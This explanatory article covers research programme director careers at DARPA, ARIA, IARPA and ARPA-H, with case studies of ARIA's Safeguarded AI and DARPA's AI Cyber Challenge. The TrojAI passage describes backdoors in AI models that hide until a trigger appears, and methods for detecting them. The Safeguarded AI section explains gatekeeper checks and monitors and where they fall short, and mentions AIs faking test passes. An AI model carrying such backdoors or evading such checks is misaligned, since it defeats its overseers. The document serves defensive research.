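# Becoming a research programme director as a career path in AI safety

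## What a research programme director does and how one is chosen

A research programme director designs a technical research programme, picks the teams to carry it out and steers them for a fixed term of a few years. An agency, usually a public one, funds each programme with tens of millions of pounds or dollars. The job developed at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US Department of Defense created in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. DARPA and the American agencies that copied it call the post "program manager", while Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) calls it "Programme Director".

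A term as a research programme director is worth considering for technical experts who want safer AI. A director decides what dozens of other researchers work on, so the argument is that in a few years they can bring about more safety research than they would have produced alone.

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who was a programme manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and now runs ARIA, makes a general case for the job in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). She invites readers to imagine what they could solve "with a hundred of the world's best researchers" and describes the work as a professor's job moved up one level. The manager writes the call for grant proposals instead of a proposal, supervises research groups instead of doctoral students, and very rarely does technical work. Fisher wrote the essay to recruit programme managers when she was about to return to DARPA in a senior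 post, so it is stronger evidence of how the work goes than of whether it is better than doing research.

The job is based on the ARPA model, in which directors on limited terms, rather than review panels, choose the goals and projects and then actively manage the projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) contrasts this model with practice at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of university research. NSF programme managers generally inherit existing programmes, must submit proposals to peer review panels, and fund projects mainly according to the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager starts new programmes, may skip peer review, and in effect decides which projects begin and end, although the agency's leadership has to agree. DARPA runs no laboratories. By Fisher's figures, roughly 100 DARPA managers oversaw thousands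 of researchers and about $3.5 billion a year in 2021, or about $35 million each.

### From idea to handover

A programme starts as one person's idea, often before that person has the job. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, applicants send in a résumé and a preliminary proposal for a new programme. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programmes there from 2017 to 2023, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates give a practice pitch, and that nine times out of ten those hired end up running an altered version of that programme or a different one. Elliott arrived with a plan for AI in scientific modelling. Before he had sold that as a full programme, he was already excited about AI that could follow the dynamics of a small human team and coach it, and this too became a programme. Refining an idea mostly means asking many people what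 they need and what might be possible. ARIA calls this stage discovery and expects its directors to travel to every region and nation of the UK for it.

The next step is the pitch, which at DARPA is made to a council of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leadership. Fisher describes thirty minutes of presentation, thirty minutes of questions and, shortly afterwards, a decision either to go ahead or to rework the proposal.

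Once a programme is approved, the manager finds teams by publishing a call for proposals. The call sets out the programme's goals, what each team should do and how the teams should work together. Fisher warns that the programme will fail if researchers do not understand the call. A programme usually has several technical areas, each with its own call or its own part of one. Elliott's coaching programme had one area for the AI agents, one for the psychology and social science of teams, and one for a single group that would build a virtual test bed, design the experiments and evaluate the other teams. Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme listed in ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, is about tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another in untrusted surroundings. One track of its recent call offers four to six teams between £200,000 and £2 million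 each to build open-source tools, and another pays for fundamental research, including three research centres.

A committee of government experts helps the DARPA manager judge the proposals against published criteria, and the office's leadership approves the choice. Fisher found this quite unlike reviewing for the NSF, because the success of her own programme depended on the proposals she was judging. DARPA calls a funded team a "performer" and ARIA calls it a "Creator".

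Once the contracts are in place, the manager's work includes many meetings. Elliott lists a kick-off lasting several days, a gathering of as many as 200 people every six months, working-group calls five times a week, and site visits where the manager spends a whole day reviewing one team's work. The manager looks for links between teams that the teams have missed, groups that are stuck or short of resources, results ready for use outside the laboratory, and approaches that no longer deserve funding. Managers are supervised more lightly, generally briefing their superiors once a year. Elliott admits that he took on too many programmes at once and that things began to be overlooked, even with good support staff.

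Managers can change a programme while it runs, in response to what they find. At ARPA-H, a US health agency, they may re-scope, extend or cancel projects according to performance (*What is a Program Manager?*). Elliott made such a change in his own portfolio. Over four years he had put perhaps $10 million to $12 million into older language-processing methods for extracting causal knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced those methods with a fine-tuned model, which did as well on the first pass and in some cases a lot better. He counts this as a technical failure of foresight, though a funder bound to its original plan would have kept paying for the old method.

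Outright failure is common, and the agencies defend it. Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), estimated in Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* that about 20 percent of IARPA's programmes and as many as half of its research efforts ended short of a solution. His figures are rough and some years old. He said a failure rate of 10 percent would mean the agency was choosing problems that were too easy.

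The last stage is handing the results over to users. Elliott sees a tension here, because the handover needs someone patient enough to go from office to office in a bureaucracy, while the agency hires people for their big ideas. DARPA has a large advantage because the armed forces are a built-in customer with plenty of money. Safety research on frontier AI has no such customer. The companies that build the models would have to adopt the results, and a programme director cannot order them to.

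### The Heilmeier questions and a helicopter

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a short list of questions that anyone proposing a programme must answer before it is funded. IARPA and ARPA-H have also adopted them. They are easiest to understand through a real programme, such as Fisher's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which she conceived, persuaded DARPA to fund, and managed for the first half of its life. Most of the answers come from her 2021 essay, and "reconstructed" marks anything she does not state outright.

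- *What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?* Build practical software that attackers find very hard to break into. (Reconstructed from what she reports the programme demonstrated.)
- *How do people do it today, and what are the limits?* Developers test their software and patch the holes that turn up, which never shows that no holes remain. (Reconstructed.) Formal verification, proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification, offered an alternative, but conventional wisdom held that it worked only on toy problems.
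- *What is new, and why should it succeed?* HACMS would apply such proofs to the software of working vehicles. (Reconstructed.) On the prospects of success Fisher reports only that DARPA decided the methods "offered the possibility of building more secure systems".
- *Who cares?* The US military, whose aircraft and vehicles run on software that an enemy could attack. (Reconstructed; Fisher speaks of important consequences for national security.)
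- *What are the risks?* The sceptics might be right, and the proofs might prove too laborious for any system of useful size. (Reconstructed.)
- *How much will it cost?* $80 million.
- *How long will it take?* Four and a half years. Both this and the cost describe the programme as it ran; the figures in the original pitch may have differed.
- *What are the mid-term and final exams?* The final exam took place in 2017. A professional team of attackers tried to disrupt a Boeing helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed. An obvious mid-term would have been the same kind of attack on a small drone. (Reconstructed.)
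- *Why should DARPA get involved?* Fisher adds this one herself. DARPA exists to fund research with high risk and high reward that bears on national security, and to take the technical risk out of it.

In the final test, the attackers knew the system well and began with full control of one walled-off part of the mission computer, but they failed to break out of it. In 2021 DARPA also invited anyone at the hacker convention DEF CON to break wirelessly into a small open-source copter that HACMS researchers had built, and nobody managed it. Two failed attacks cannot show that no attack would work, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote into the specification. Still, HACMS was meant to refute a specific belief about toy problems, and its success on a helicopter with people in it fairly refutes that belief. Fisher had left DARPA about three years before the flight.

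### Why the job has an end date

Her early departure was normal. DARPA puts an expiry date on every manager's badge, and Fisher gives three reasons why. People work with urgency when they have to realise an idea by a fixed date. Nobody stays long enough to build an empire. New managers also bring new ideas, whereas after a few years the agency "has likely sucked all the surprise out of you". ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) adds that a deadline forces directors to cut projects that are not working and put more resources into the promising ones.

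The Congressional Research Service reports DARPA's estimate that a quarter of its managers leave each year. It also reports complaints that this turnover loses institutional knowledge, so new managers may repeat old work. Current and former managers also recruit their successors, which critics say has led to a shortage of women and too much reliance on the same network of researchers. The arguments for term limits come largely from the agencies and from people who have done well in them. These arguments are plausible but untested, since neither Fisher nor ARIA offers a comparison with directors who stayed on.

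A director who takes the job to pursue a particular idea should expect somebody else to finish the work, and perhaps to change its direction. DARPA now appoints managers for two years, with a possible extension to four, and a programme as long as HACMS would outlast even four years. ARPA-H tells applicants that handing programmes to new managers is customary. ARIA did so in 2026, when David "davidad" Dalrymple passed Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurance for AI, to Nora Ammann.

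### The agencies compared

This section compares five organisations. Four are public funders, and the job terms given here come from their own notices. IARPA's come from a vacancy notice issued by its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ARIA's terms for its third cohort come from its listing as reposted on the job board Escape the City, and an ARIA page for the previous cohort has the same rules on vetting and visas. The fifth organisation, Speculative Technologies, is a non-profit and is relevant here mainly as a place to train.

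| Organisation | Mission | Term | Programme budget | Nationality and vetting | Work relevant to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (UK) | Breakthrough research that benefits the UK | 3 years, possible 2-year extension | About £50m | Right to work in the UK (ARIA can sponsor a visa); national security vetting | Safeguarded AI |
| DARPA (US) | High-risk research for national security | 2 years, extendable to 4 | Varies; HACMS cost $80m | US citizenship; security clearance | AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws |
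| IARPA (US) | High-risk research for the intelligence agencies | 3–5 years by its own description | Not stated; the agency's total is classified | US citizenship; Top Secret clearance | TrojAI, on hidden backdoors in AI models |
| ARPA-H (US) | Health research too risky for other funders | 3 years, renewable to 6 | Varies; two recent efforts run to $156m and $204m | No foreign nationals; background check, no clearance | "Trustworthy AI" as part of one focus area |
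| Speculative Technologies (non-profit) | Through Brains, science that has no commercial market yet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Brains, a training scheme open to more than AI |

For anybody who is not a US citizen, that leaves one public agency out of four.

IARPA's parent office, ODNI, has been shrinking. In August 2025 the administration said it would cut ODNI's budget by more than $700 million a year, according to *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* (Tucker and Madhani, 2025). IARPA has survived, and in April 2026 it released five AI research programmes under a framework meant to deliver tools to the intelligence agencies faster (IARPA, 2026). In July it opened a platform to connect companies with those agencies, according to *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026). The five programmes use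 AI to extract information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online video, but they are not about AI safety.

Congress may order further relevant work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require IARPA to study how the intelligence agencies' use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, and what vulnerabilities arise when an adversary's AI systems interact with the agencies' own.

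The ODNI vacancy notice for IARPA programme managers variously gives the term as two years plus one, three to five years, and no more than five years in total, so an applicant would have to ask which applies. Candidates answer the Heilmeier questions in two pages and also write short essays, including one on how they would advance the president's executive orders. In 2020, IARPA's *Careers* also listed a polygraph examination.

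TrojAI is an example of what IARPA can do for AI safety when a manager chooses to. It dealt with backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model that have no visible effect in ordinary testing but make it misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 from detecting backdoors to removing them. IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a page archived in 2020, lists Jeff Alstott as TrojAI's manager. Another manager, Kristopher Reese, wrote the final report with the test teams and the funded teams.

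In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that the teams developed two main ways to detect a backdoor after training. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation, but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitive rounds. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, and Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis" for which the traditional detection methods are obsolete. GPT-2 was new when IARPA announced the programme, and the teams could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023. The programme had been designed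 for an earlier generation of AI and had to adapt.

ARPA-H is younger and richer, and its budget is in dispute. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) requests $945 million for the 2027 financial year. The administration requested the same amount for 2026, but Congress gave $1.5 billion. In January 2026 the agency had about 30 managers, and its director, Alicia Jackson, hoped to hire up to 20 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China*. The administration had fired her predecessor in February 2025. According to the budget request, managers design programmes "that align with administration priorities". The request includes AI as one element of healthcare security, and a safety researcher would have to frame a proposal as a health programme. ARPA-H also forbids managers to co-author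 papers with researchers funded by the programmes they oversee, which could limit a scientist who wants to keep publishing.

### Training for the job and getting it

DARPA traditionally looked for people with big ideas, drive and the ability to communicate. Elliott says it gave little thought to management experience. Lacking it himself, he took longer than he would have liked to learn that a programme is a social organism as well as a technical plan. He has since worked with Ben Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies on an accelerator called Brains, which trains and mentors people who want to direct programmes at an ARPA-style agency, start a focused research organisation (a body set up to solve one scientific problem) or found another kind of scientific non-profit. Elliott compares it to Y Combinator, which coaches new start-ups, except that the ventures are non-profit and their science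 is not yet commercial. Brains is a sensible preparation, but his interview gives no syllabus and no record of how many trainees became directors.

More than 300 people applied for the eight places in ARIA's second cohort of programme directors, which it announced in April 2025. ARIA's *How we found our new Programme Directors* (2025) explains that the application asked how the candidate would direct £50 million towards a step-change in human progress. Senior staff then interviewed selected applicants and pressed them for ideas that sounded implausible, or for a version of their vision that they "would be embarrassed to say out loud". Outside experts joined a technical interview on each candidate's field. Finalists spent a day together giving short talks and working in groups. ARIA watched how they responded to other people's ideas as closely as how they presented their own.

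The criteria included independent thinking, adaptability and the ability to lead with conviction. For that cohort, ARIA added "value perception", the ability to connect a technical idea with a practical use. A strong publication record would not have been enough. A safety researcher's odds are hard to estimate from the headline ratio, because the eight places covered all of science and engineering and ARIA wanted a mixed group.

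For the third cohort, ARIA asks for deep knowledge of at least one technical field, research experience in that field, and experience beyond traditional academic work. It now also wants judgement about where AI could remove bottlenecks in other fields. Directors don't need to arrive with a finished plan, but their programme must fit one of ARIA's existing "opportunity spaces", the broad areas it funds. They must spend at least three days a week at its London headquarters in the first and third weeks of each month. According to Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, applications closed on 28 September 2026, online interviews ran through October and November, the finalists meet in person on 10 December, and the new directors start in May 2027.

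ARIA opened its second call in September 2024 and its third in August 2026. If it keeps to that interval, anyone who missed this round will have to wait until 2028. ARPA-H takes applications all year, and DARPA is always hiring because a quarter of its managers leave each year.

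## A director's programme followed over time: Safeguarded AI at ARIA

David Dalrymple came to ARIA in 2023 with a plan for making AI safe, and ARIA gave him £59 million to try it. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is reliable and trustworthy. The Next Web (2024) called the programme his "brainchild" when it launched in April 2024. Within two years of the launch, he had cancelled its largest award and handed the programme to someone else.

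### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple started from a complaint about testing. Developers usually check a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, by asking it a finite set of questions or by having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Either method can reveal a danger, but neither can rule one out, because users will try prompts that the testers never thought of. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that set out the case for the programme, wanted a guarantee covering every starting condition in an infinite family *I*:

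for every condition *C* in *I*, P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*

Here *p* is a level of risk that people accept in advance. The plan for reaching such a guarantee had four steps. One of Dalrymple's examples, an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, illustrates them.

1. *Model the world.* Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, demand and faults, and people audit it. The model has to handle both risks with known probabilities and uncertainties that nobody can put a number on.
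2. *Say what "safe" means.* The specification is a formula about events in the model. One example in the thesis allows a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. *Train an AI and find a proof.* One AI learns to run the grid. Another searches for a proof certificate, an argument that a simple program can check however much computing it took to find.
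4. *Check the proof.* The "gatekeeper" lets the AI run the grid only if the certificate holds. In a variant, it checks each action just before the AI takes it, and a backup controller takes over if the check fails or runs out of time.

One type of certificate shows why checking can be much easier than searching. Suppose a function *V* gives every state of the grid a number that is never negative, is at least 1 in any blackout, and on average never rises from one moment to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most the value of *V* at the start. If that value is 0.0001, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Finding *V* is the hard part, and a neural network can do it. The checker only has to confirm the three properties. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a Safeguarded AI project that applies these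 certificates to requirements about the order of events over time.

### Three objections and the money behind each

Dalrymple wrote that most people considered guarantees of this kind impossible or impractical. He gave each of the programme's three technical areas an objection to disprove.

| Technical area | Objection | Planned answer | Funding announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications | Up to £3.5m for the first year of theory; £14.2m for software | Continues, with more money |
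| TA2, Machine Learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | £18m | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use the result | A working system in a real organisation | £5.4m for the first phase | ARIA dropped the second phase in 2026 and turned to cybersecurity |

The two TA1 figures come from funding notices (Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*), and the TA3 figure comes from ARIA itself.

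ARIA funded quite different kinds of team. It lists 22 theory projects, most of them led by university mathematicians and computer scientists. Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, for example, and Vanessa Kosoy of the non-profit ALTER led a project on the learning theory behind AI safety. Dalrymple expected to change the theorists' problems every quarter or even every month, and to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work. ARIA chose nine teams for the first phase of work on practical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH, which leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs move through it.

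A more basic difficulty is that even a flawless proof applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers leave some type of fault out of the model, the guarantee does not cover it. Dalrymple's answers were human audits, models that allow for unknown probabilities, and monitors that raise an alarm when incoming data stop fitting the model. These help, but a monitor can detect only what its sensors measure. He also looked for applications that scientists can already understand, measure and predict. These include power grids and supply chains, but exclude much of what people ask a general-purpose chatbot to do.

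The plan could reduce the danger from advanced AI only if the companies and governments behind it agreed to use the most powerful systems inside such safeguards. Dalrymple used game theory to argue that this agreement could become stable, meaning that no party would gain by breaking it alone, if the work needed to release unconstrained AI safely took less than 15 years and safeguarded AI delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In an expanded version of the thesis, he put current expectations at 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped that a successful programme would move them to 13 years and 6 percent. The model is deliberately simplified, but it shows that he wanted to use the technical demonstrations to change what powerful people believed was feasible.

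### Stopping the £18 million phase

In June 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning work. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered the whole £18 million to a single British non-profit, which would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Companies and universities could apply only by setting up a separate non-profit, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The standards were strict because Dalrymple believed success would also make AI easier to misuse. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing. It also asked applicants to predict how their results would develop over the two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

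Dalrymple soon changed his view of that progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and so had measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon appear in commercial models anyway.

Around the deadline of 1 October, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. He had not realised he could abandon the selection so late. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, Fisher's predecessor, who also agreed. ARIA published the decision on 28 November.

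Joshua Elliott had replaced older language methods at DARPA for much the same reason, but Dalrymple stopped the work before it began and saved nearly a third of his budget. Few funders would cancel a competition of this size after one conversation and a call. However, this account is ARIA's own and leaves out the applicants' side. Much of the wasted effort was theirs, since they had spent months on proposals for an award that no longer existed.

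The cancellation also left a gap in the plan, because the new non-profit was supposed to take over and maintain the programme's software from September 2027. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann lists the software's long-term maintenance among the questions she has yet to answer.

Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than the first thesis assumed and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The faster progress explains why ARIA no longer needed to fund the machine-learning work, but the lower chance of agreement weakened the case for the whole plan, which depended on the major developers adopting it. The original plan had also allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. When ARIA dropped the second phase of applications in early 2026, it said that events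 had disproved this.

As a result, the programme never tested two of the three objections in the way Dalrymple had planned. Nobody in the programme built a certified controller that outperforms ordinary ones, and no organisation is running a grid or a supply chain behind a gatekeeper. The sceptics may still be right about both objections. The programme set out in 2024 to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI differently, but it now aims to make society better able to withstand AI that others deploy as they like. ARIA describes the core mission as unchanged, which is fair only as far as the mathematical toolkit is concerned.

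### Ammann's programme

Ammann became programme director in spring 2026, after Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. He stayed on as technical advisor, and ARIA left the TA1 teams' contracts unchanged. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, and ARIA says she had "effectively been running" it alongside Dalrymple. Earlier, she co-founded and led Principles of Intelligence, a research initiative concerned with AI risk, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann*. Because there was so much continuity, the handover reveals little about how a programme fares under a newcomer.

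Her thesis starts from the fact that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. She moved the £18 million to TA1, which is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software. One planned component is a database that stores a theorem only if a valid proof comes with it. Another is a set of interfaces that let the people in charge read and question the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes are most likely to survive once machines write and check the proofs. A fourth part of TA1 funds social scientists to study who should decide what level of risk a specification allows.

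Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application. HACMS had shown that formally verified software can withstand expert attackers, but writing the proofs took far more labour as systems grew larger, and AI may now be able to do most of that work. Dalrymple also expected software to give results sooner than physical infrastructure. The need for secure software is also growing, because AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws. ARIA points out in its call for proposals that defenders must secure every entry point because attackers need only one working chain of weaknesses.

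The £20 million call opened on 18 May 2026 and closed on 1 July. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, it offered "blue teams" between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a "red team" £2 million to £3 million to attack that software. Teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their ambitions as AI improves. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay making ARIA's case for the call, compares the possible result to the worldwide effort to fix computers before the year 2000.

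By the end of October, ARIA had chosen eight projects and committed £22 million to them. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since reopened the call for blue teams and now reviews new proposals every quarter.

The announced sums add up to more than the programme's £59 million. The theory, software and first applications calls, the £18 million that Ammann moved and the £22 million for cybersecurity total about £63 million, not counting the social science or later years of theory. Some of these amounts must overlap, or ARIA spent less than it announced.

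Published results are modest so far, and most are theoretical. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project. It is about combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole. At least seven of the 22 theory projects have closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, though they may have finished on schedule. The cybersecurity teams are too new to have shown much, and they have little more than a year left before the programme is due to end in December 2027.

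Meanwhile, the AI company Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, has produced a result of the kind Ammann is aiming for. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This supports Dalrymple's forecast that commercial models would acquire such abilities without ARIA's help, at least for software, which is a different problem from providing probabilistic guarantees about physical systems such as power grids.

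The same result raises doubts about how much the new programme adds. If AI companies can verify software at this scale themselves, ARIA's £22 million may pay for work that would have happened anyway. Dalrymple anticipated part of this worry in the November 2025 interview. He expected the companies to use ARIA's open-source tools and examples as training tasks, because a proof must hold in every case and so is much harder for an AI to fake than a pass on a set of tests. It is not yet known whether they will. The programme is probably needed more for things the companies have less reason to build, such as tools for auditing specifications or models that combine software with physical machinery.

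### How much the directors changed

Dalrymple clearly decided what the programme was about. Many of its theory projects use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics which he made a foundation of the plan, and another director might have funded none of them. The decision to stop the machine-learning phase was only partly his. He made the forecast that led to it, but the technology chief came up with the idea of stopping immediately, and the chief executive had to approve it. It is also impossible to separate Ammann's contribution in the first two years from Dalrymple's.

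It is harder to know how much research the money redirected. Abate and Giacobbe co-authored a paper on training neural networks to serve as proofs of stability in 2021, three years before the programme started, and might well have continued without ARIA. The paper by Capucci and Myers applies category theory to a standard tool of control engineering, the type of crossover Dalrymple hoped to fund, but they too could have done this work without ARIA.

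Judging the director's effect properly would require a second programme with similar funding and a different director, and there isn't one. If Dalrymple had kept to his plan, ARIA would now be paying a new non-profit to develop abilities that commercial models already have in part, so cancelling the award looks like a good decision. But another director might have seen the problem a year earlier, or never have planned the phase.

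## A programme with measured results: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The competition ended with a score for every team, whereas Safeguarded AI has few results to judge so far.

The challenge is AI safety work only in a broad sense. Competitors used AI to protect ordinary software, including code that hospitals and utilities depend on, and did not try to make AI systems themselves trustworthy. It helps safety indirectly, because attackers using AI will find fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. Safeguarded AI's turn to cybersecurity is motivated by the same hope.

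### Steering with a prize

A director who gives grants has to choose teams before they have done the work. In a prize competition, the director writes a test and pays whoever does best on it. This works well when a good answer is easy to recognise but nobody knows which approach will produce it. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), Fisher, who then headed the DARPA office behind the challenge, recalls that many competitors began as sceptics who expected traditional program analysis to beat AI. DARPA did not have to decide who was right, but its manager gave up some control, because nobody can order a competitor to drop a method or merge with a rival. The manager of a competition has to steer mostly through its rules.

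Perri Adams created the challenge. She became a DARPA program manager in June 2022, according to DARPA's *Ms Perri Adams*, after working there as a technical adviser. She had also helped organise the best-known hacking contest at DEF CON. The only degree in her DARPA biography, *Perri Adams*, is a bachelor's in computer science, so a doctorate is not essential for the job. Like the person who conceived HACMS, Adams did not manage her programme to the end. Andrew Carney was managing it by the semifinal in August 2024, and he saw it through the final and its aftermath.

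ARPA-H joined the challenge in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. It also pushed for attention to medical software. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final. Microsoft contributed cloud credits for the semifinal and advice throughout.

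Forty-two teams entered. The top seven semifinalists each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems (DARPA, 2024). The top three in the final won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The semifinal prize worked much like a grant, except that each team had already shown DARPA a working system. To collect any prize money, the finalists had to agree to release their systems as open-source software.

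### How the final worked

DARPA held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, but it used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture. This time the organisers copied real open-source projects and planted new flaws in them, which no person or AI model could have seen before. According to *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the final had 63 planted flaws and 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects written in C or Java. In 32 challenges the systems examined a recent set of changes, and in the other 16 they had to search a whole codebase. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention.

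Carney wanted repairs above all, since "patching is where we really change the game". The points reflected this:

- Up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, by supplying an input that triggered it.
- Up to 6 points for a repair that stopped the flaw and kept the program working.
- Up to 1 point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning was genuine.
- Up to 7 points for linking findings about the same flaw, with a deduction for a wrong link.

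The points for proofs, repairs and judgements fell steadily to half their initial value at the deadline. A team that acted immediately could earn 2 points for proving a flaw, 6 more for repairing it and 4 more for linking the proof to the repair, for a total of 12.

The organisers then multiplied each team's score on a challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90 percent accuracy a team lost almost nothing, and at 40 percent it lost 13 percent of its points. The penalty was mild enough to let teams experiment, but it still determined who came second. The security company Theori led Trail of Bits before the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind it.

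The organisers also corrected their mistakes by changing the rules between rounds, which is about as close as a competition comes to active management. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for repairing a flaw only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which was unfair to systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The organisers dropped this condition for the final, and held three unscored rounds beforehand so that everyone could find technical problems early.

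### Results and costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these combined results for all the teams:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Some press reports from the time, such as Sabin (2025) in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, say the finalists found 77 percent of the planted flaws. DARPA first counted 70 and later corrected the number to 63.

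Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and produced repairs for 11 of the 18 real flaws. Sources differ on the number of real discoveries. Zhang and colleagues give 25. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers later reproduced 27, but that several were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards. Google's automated testing service had already found one of them.

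DARPA also says that the teams spent about $152 per task, and notes that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. The comparison is shaky. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, Team Atlanta used roughly $103,000 of its cloud and model budgets, or about $2,000 for each project it analysed, so DARPA's "task" must be something smaller than a project. The $152 also leaves out two years of engineering and the $29.5 million that DARPA set aside for prizes. The tools may well be cheap to run, but the competition did not establish what it costs to repair a flaw.

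### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability, so the ranking is a poor guide to whose techniques were best. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, largely because Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then stalled, probably when one project, the network analyser Wireshark, filled about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse came last with 9.6 points; the machine that coordinated its system ran out of memory and failed. Even the winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

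Many of the study's authors belonged to Team Atlanta or other finalists, and some worked for a company that helped to run the contest, so they had good access to the data but also a stake in the competition's reputation. Still, a winning team has little reason to invent crashes in its rivals' computers.

Basic methods, mainly fuzzing, could find about half of the planted flaws. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone could not, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. Fuzzing works poorly when a flaw appears only if the input is, say, a valid PDF with a particular kind of form inside it. A language model can read the code, work out the required format and write such a file. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the systems which code had recently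 changed, which narrowed down roughly where the models had to look.

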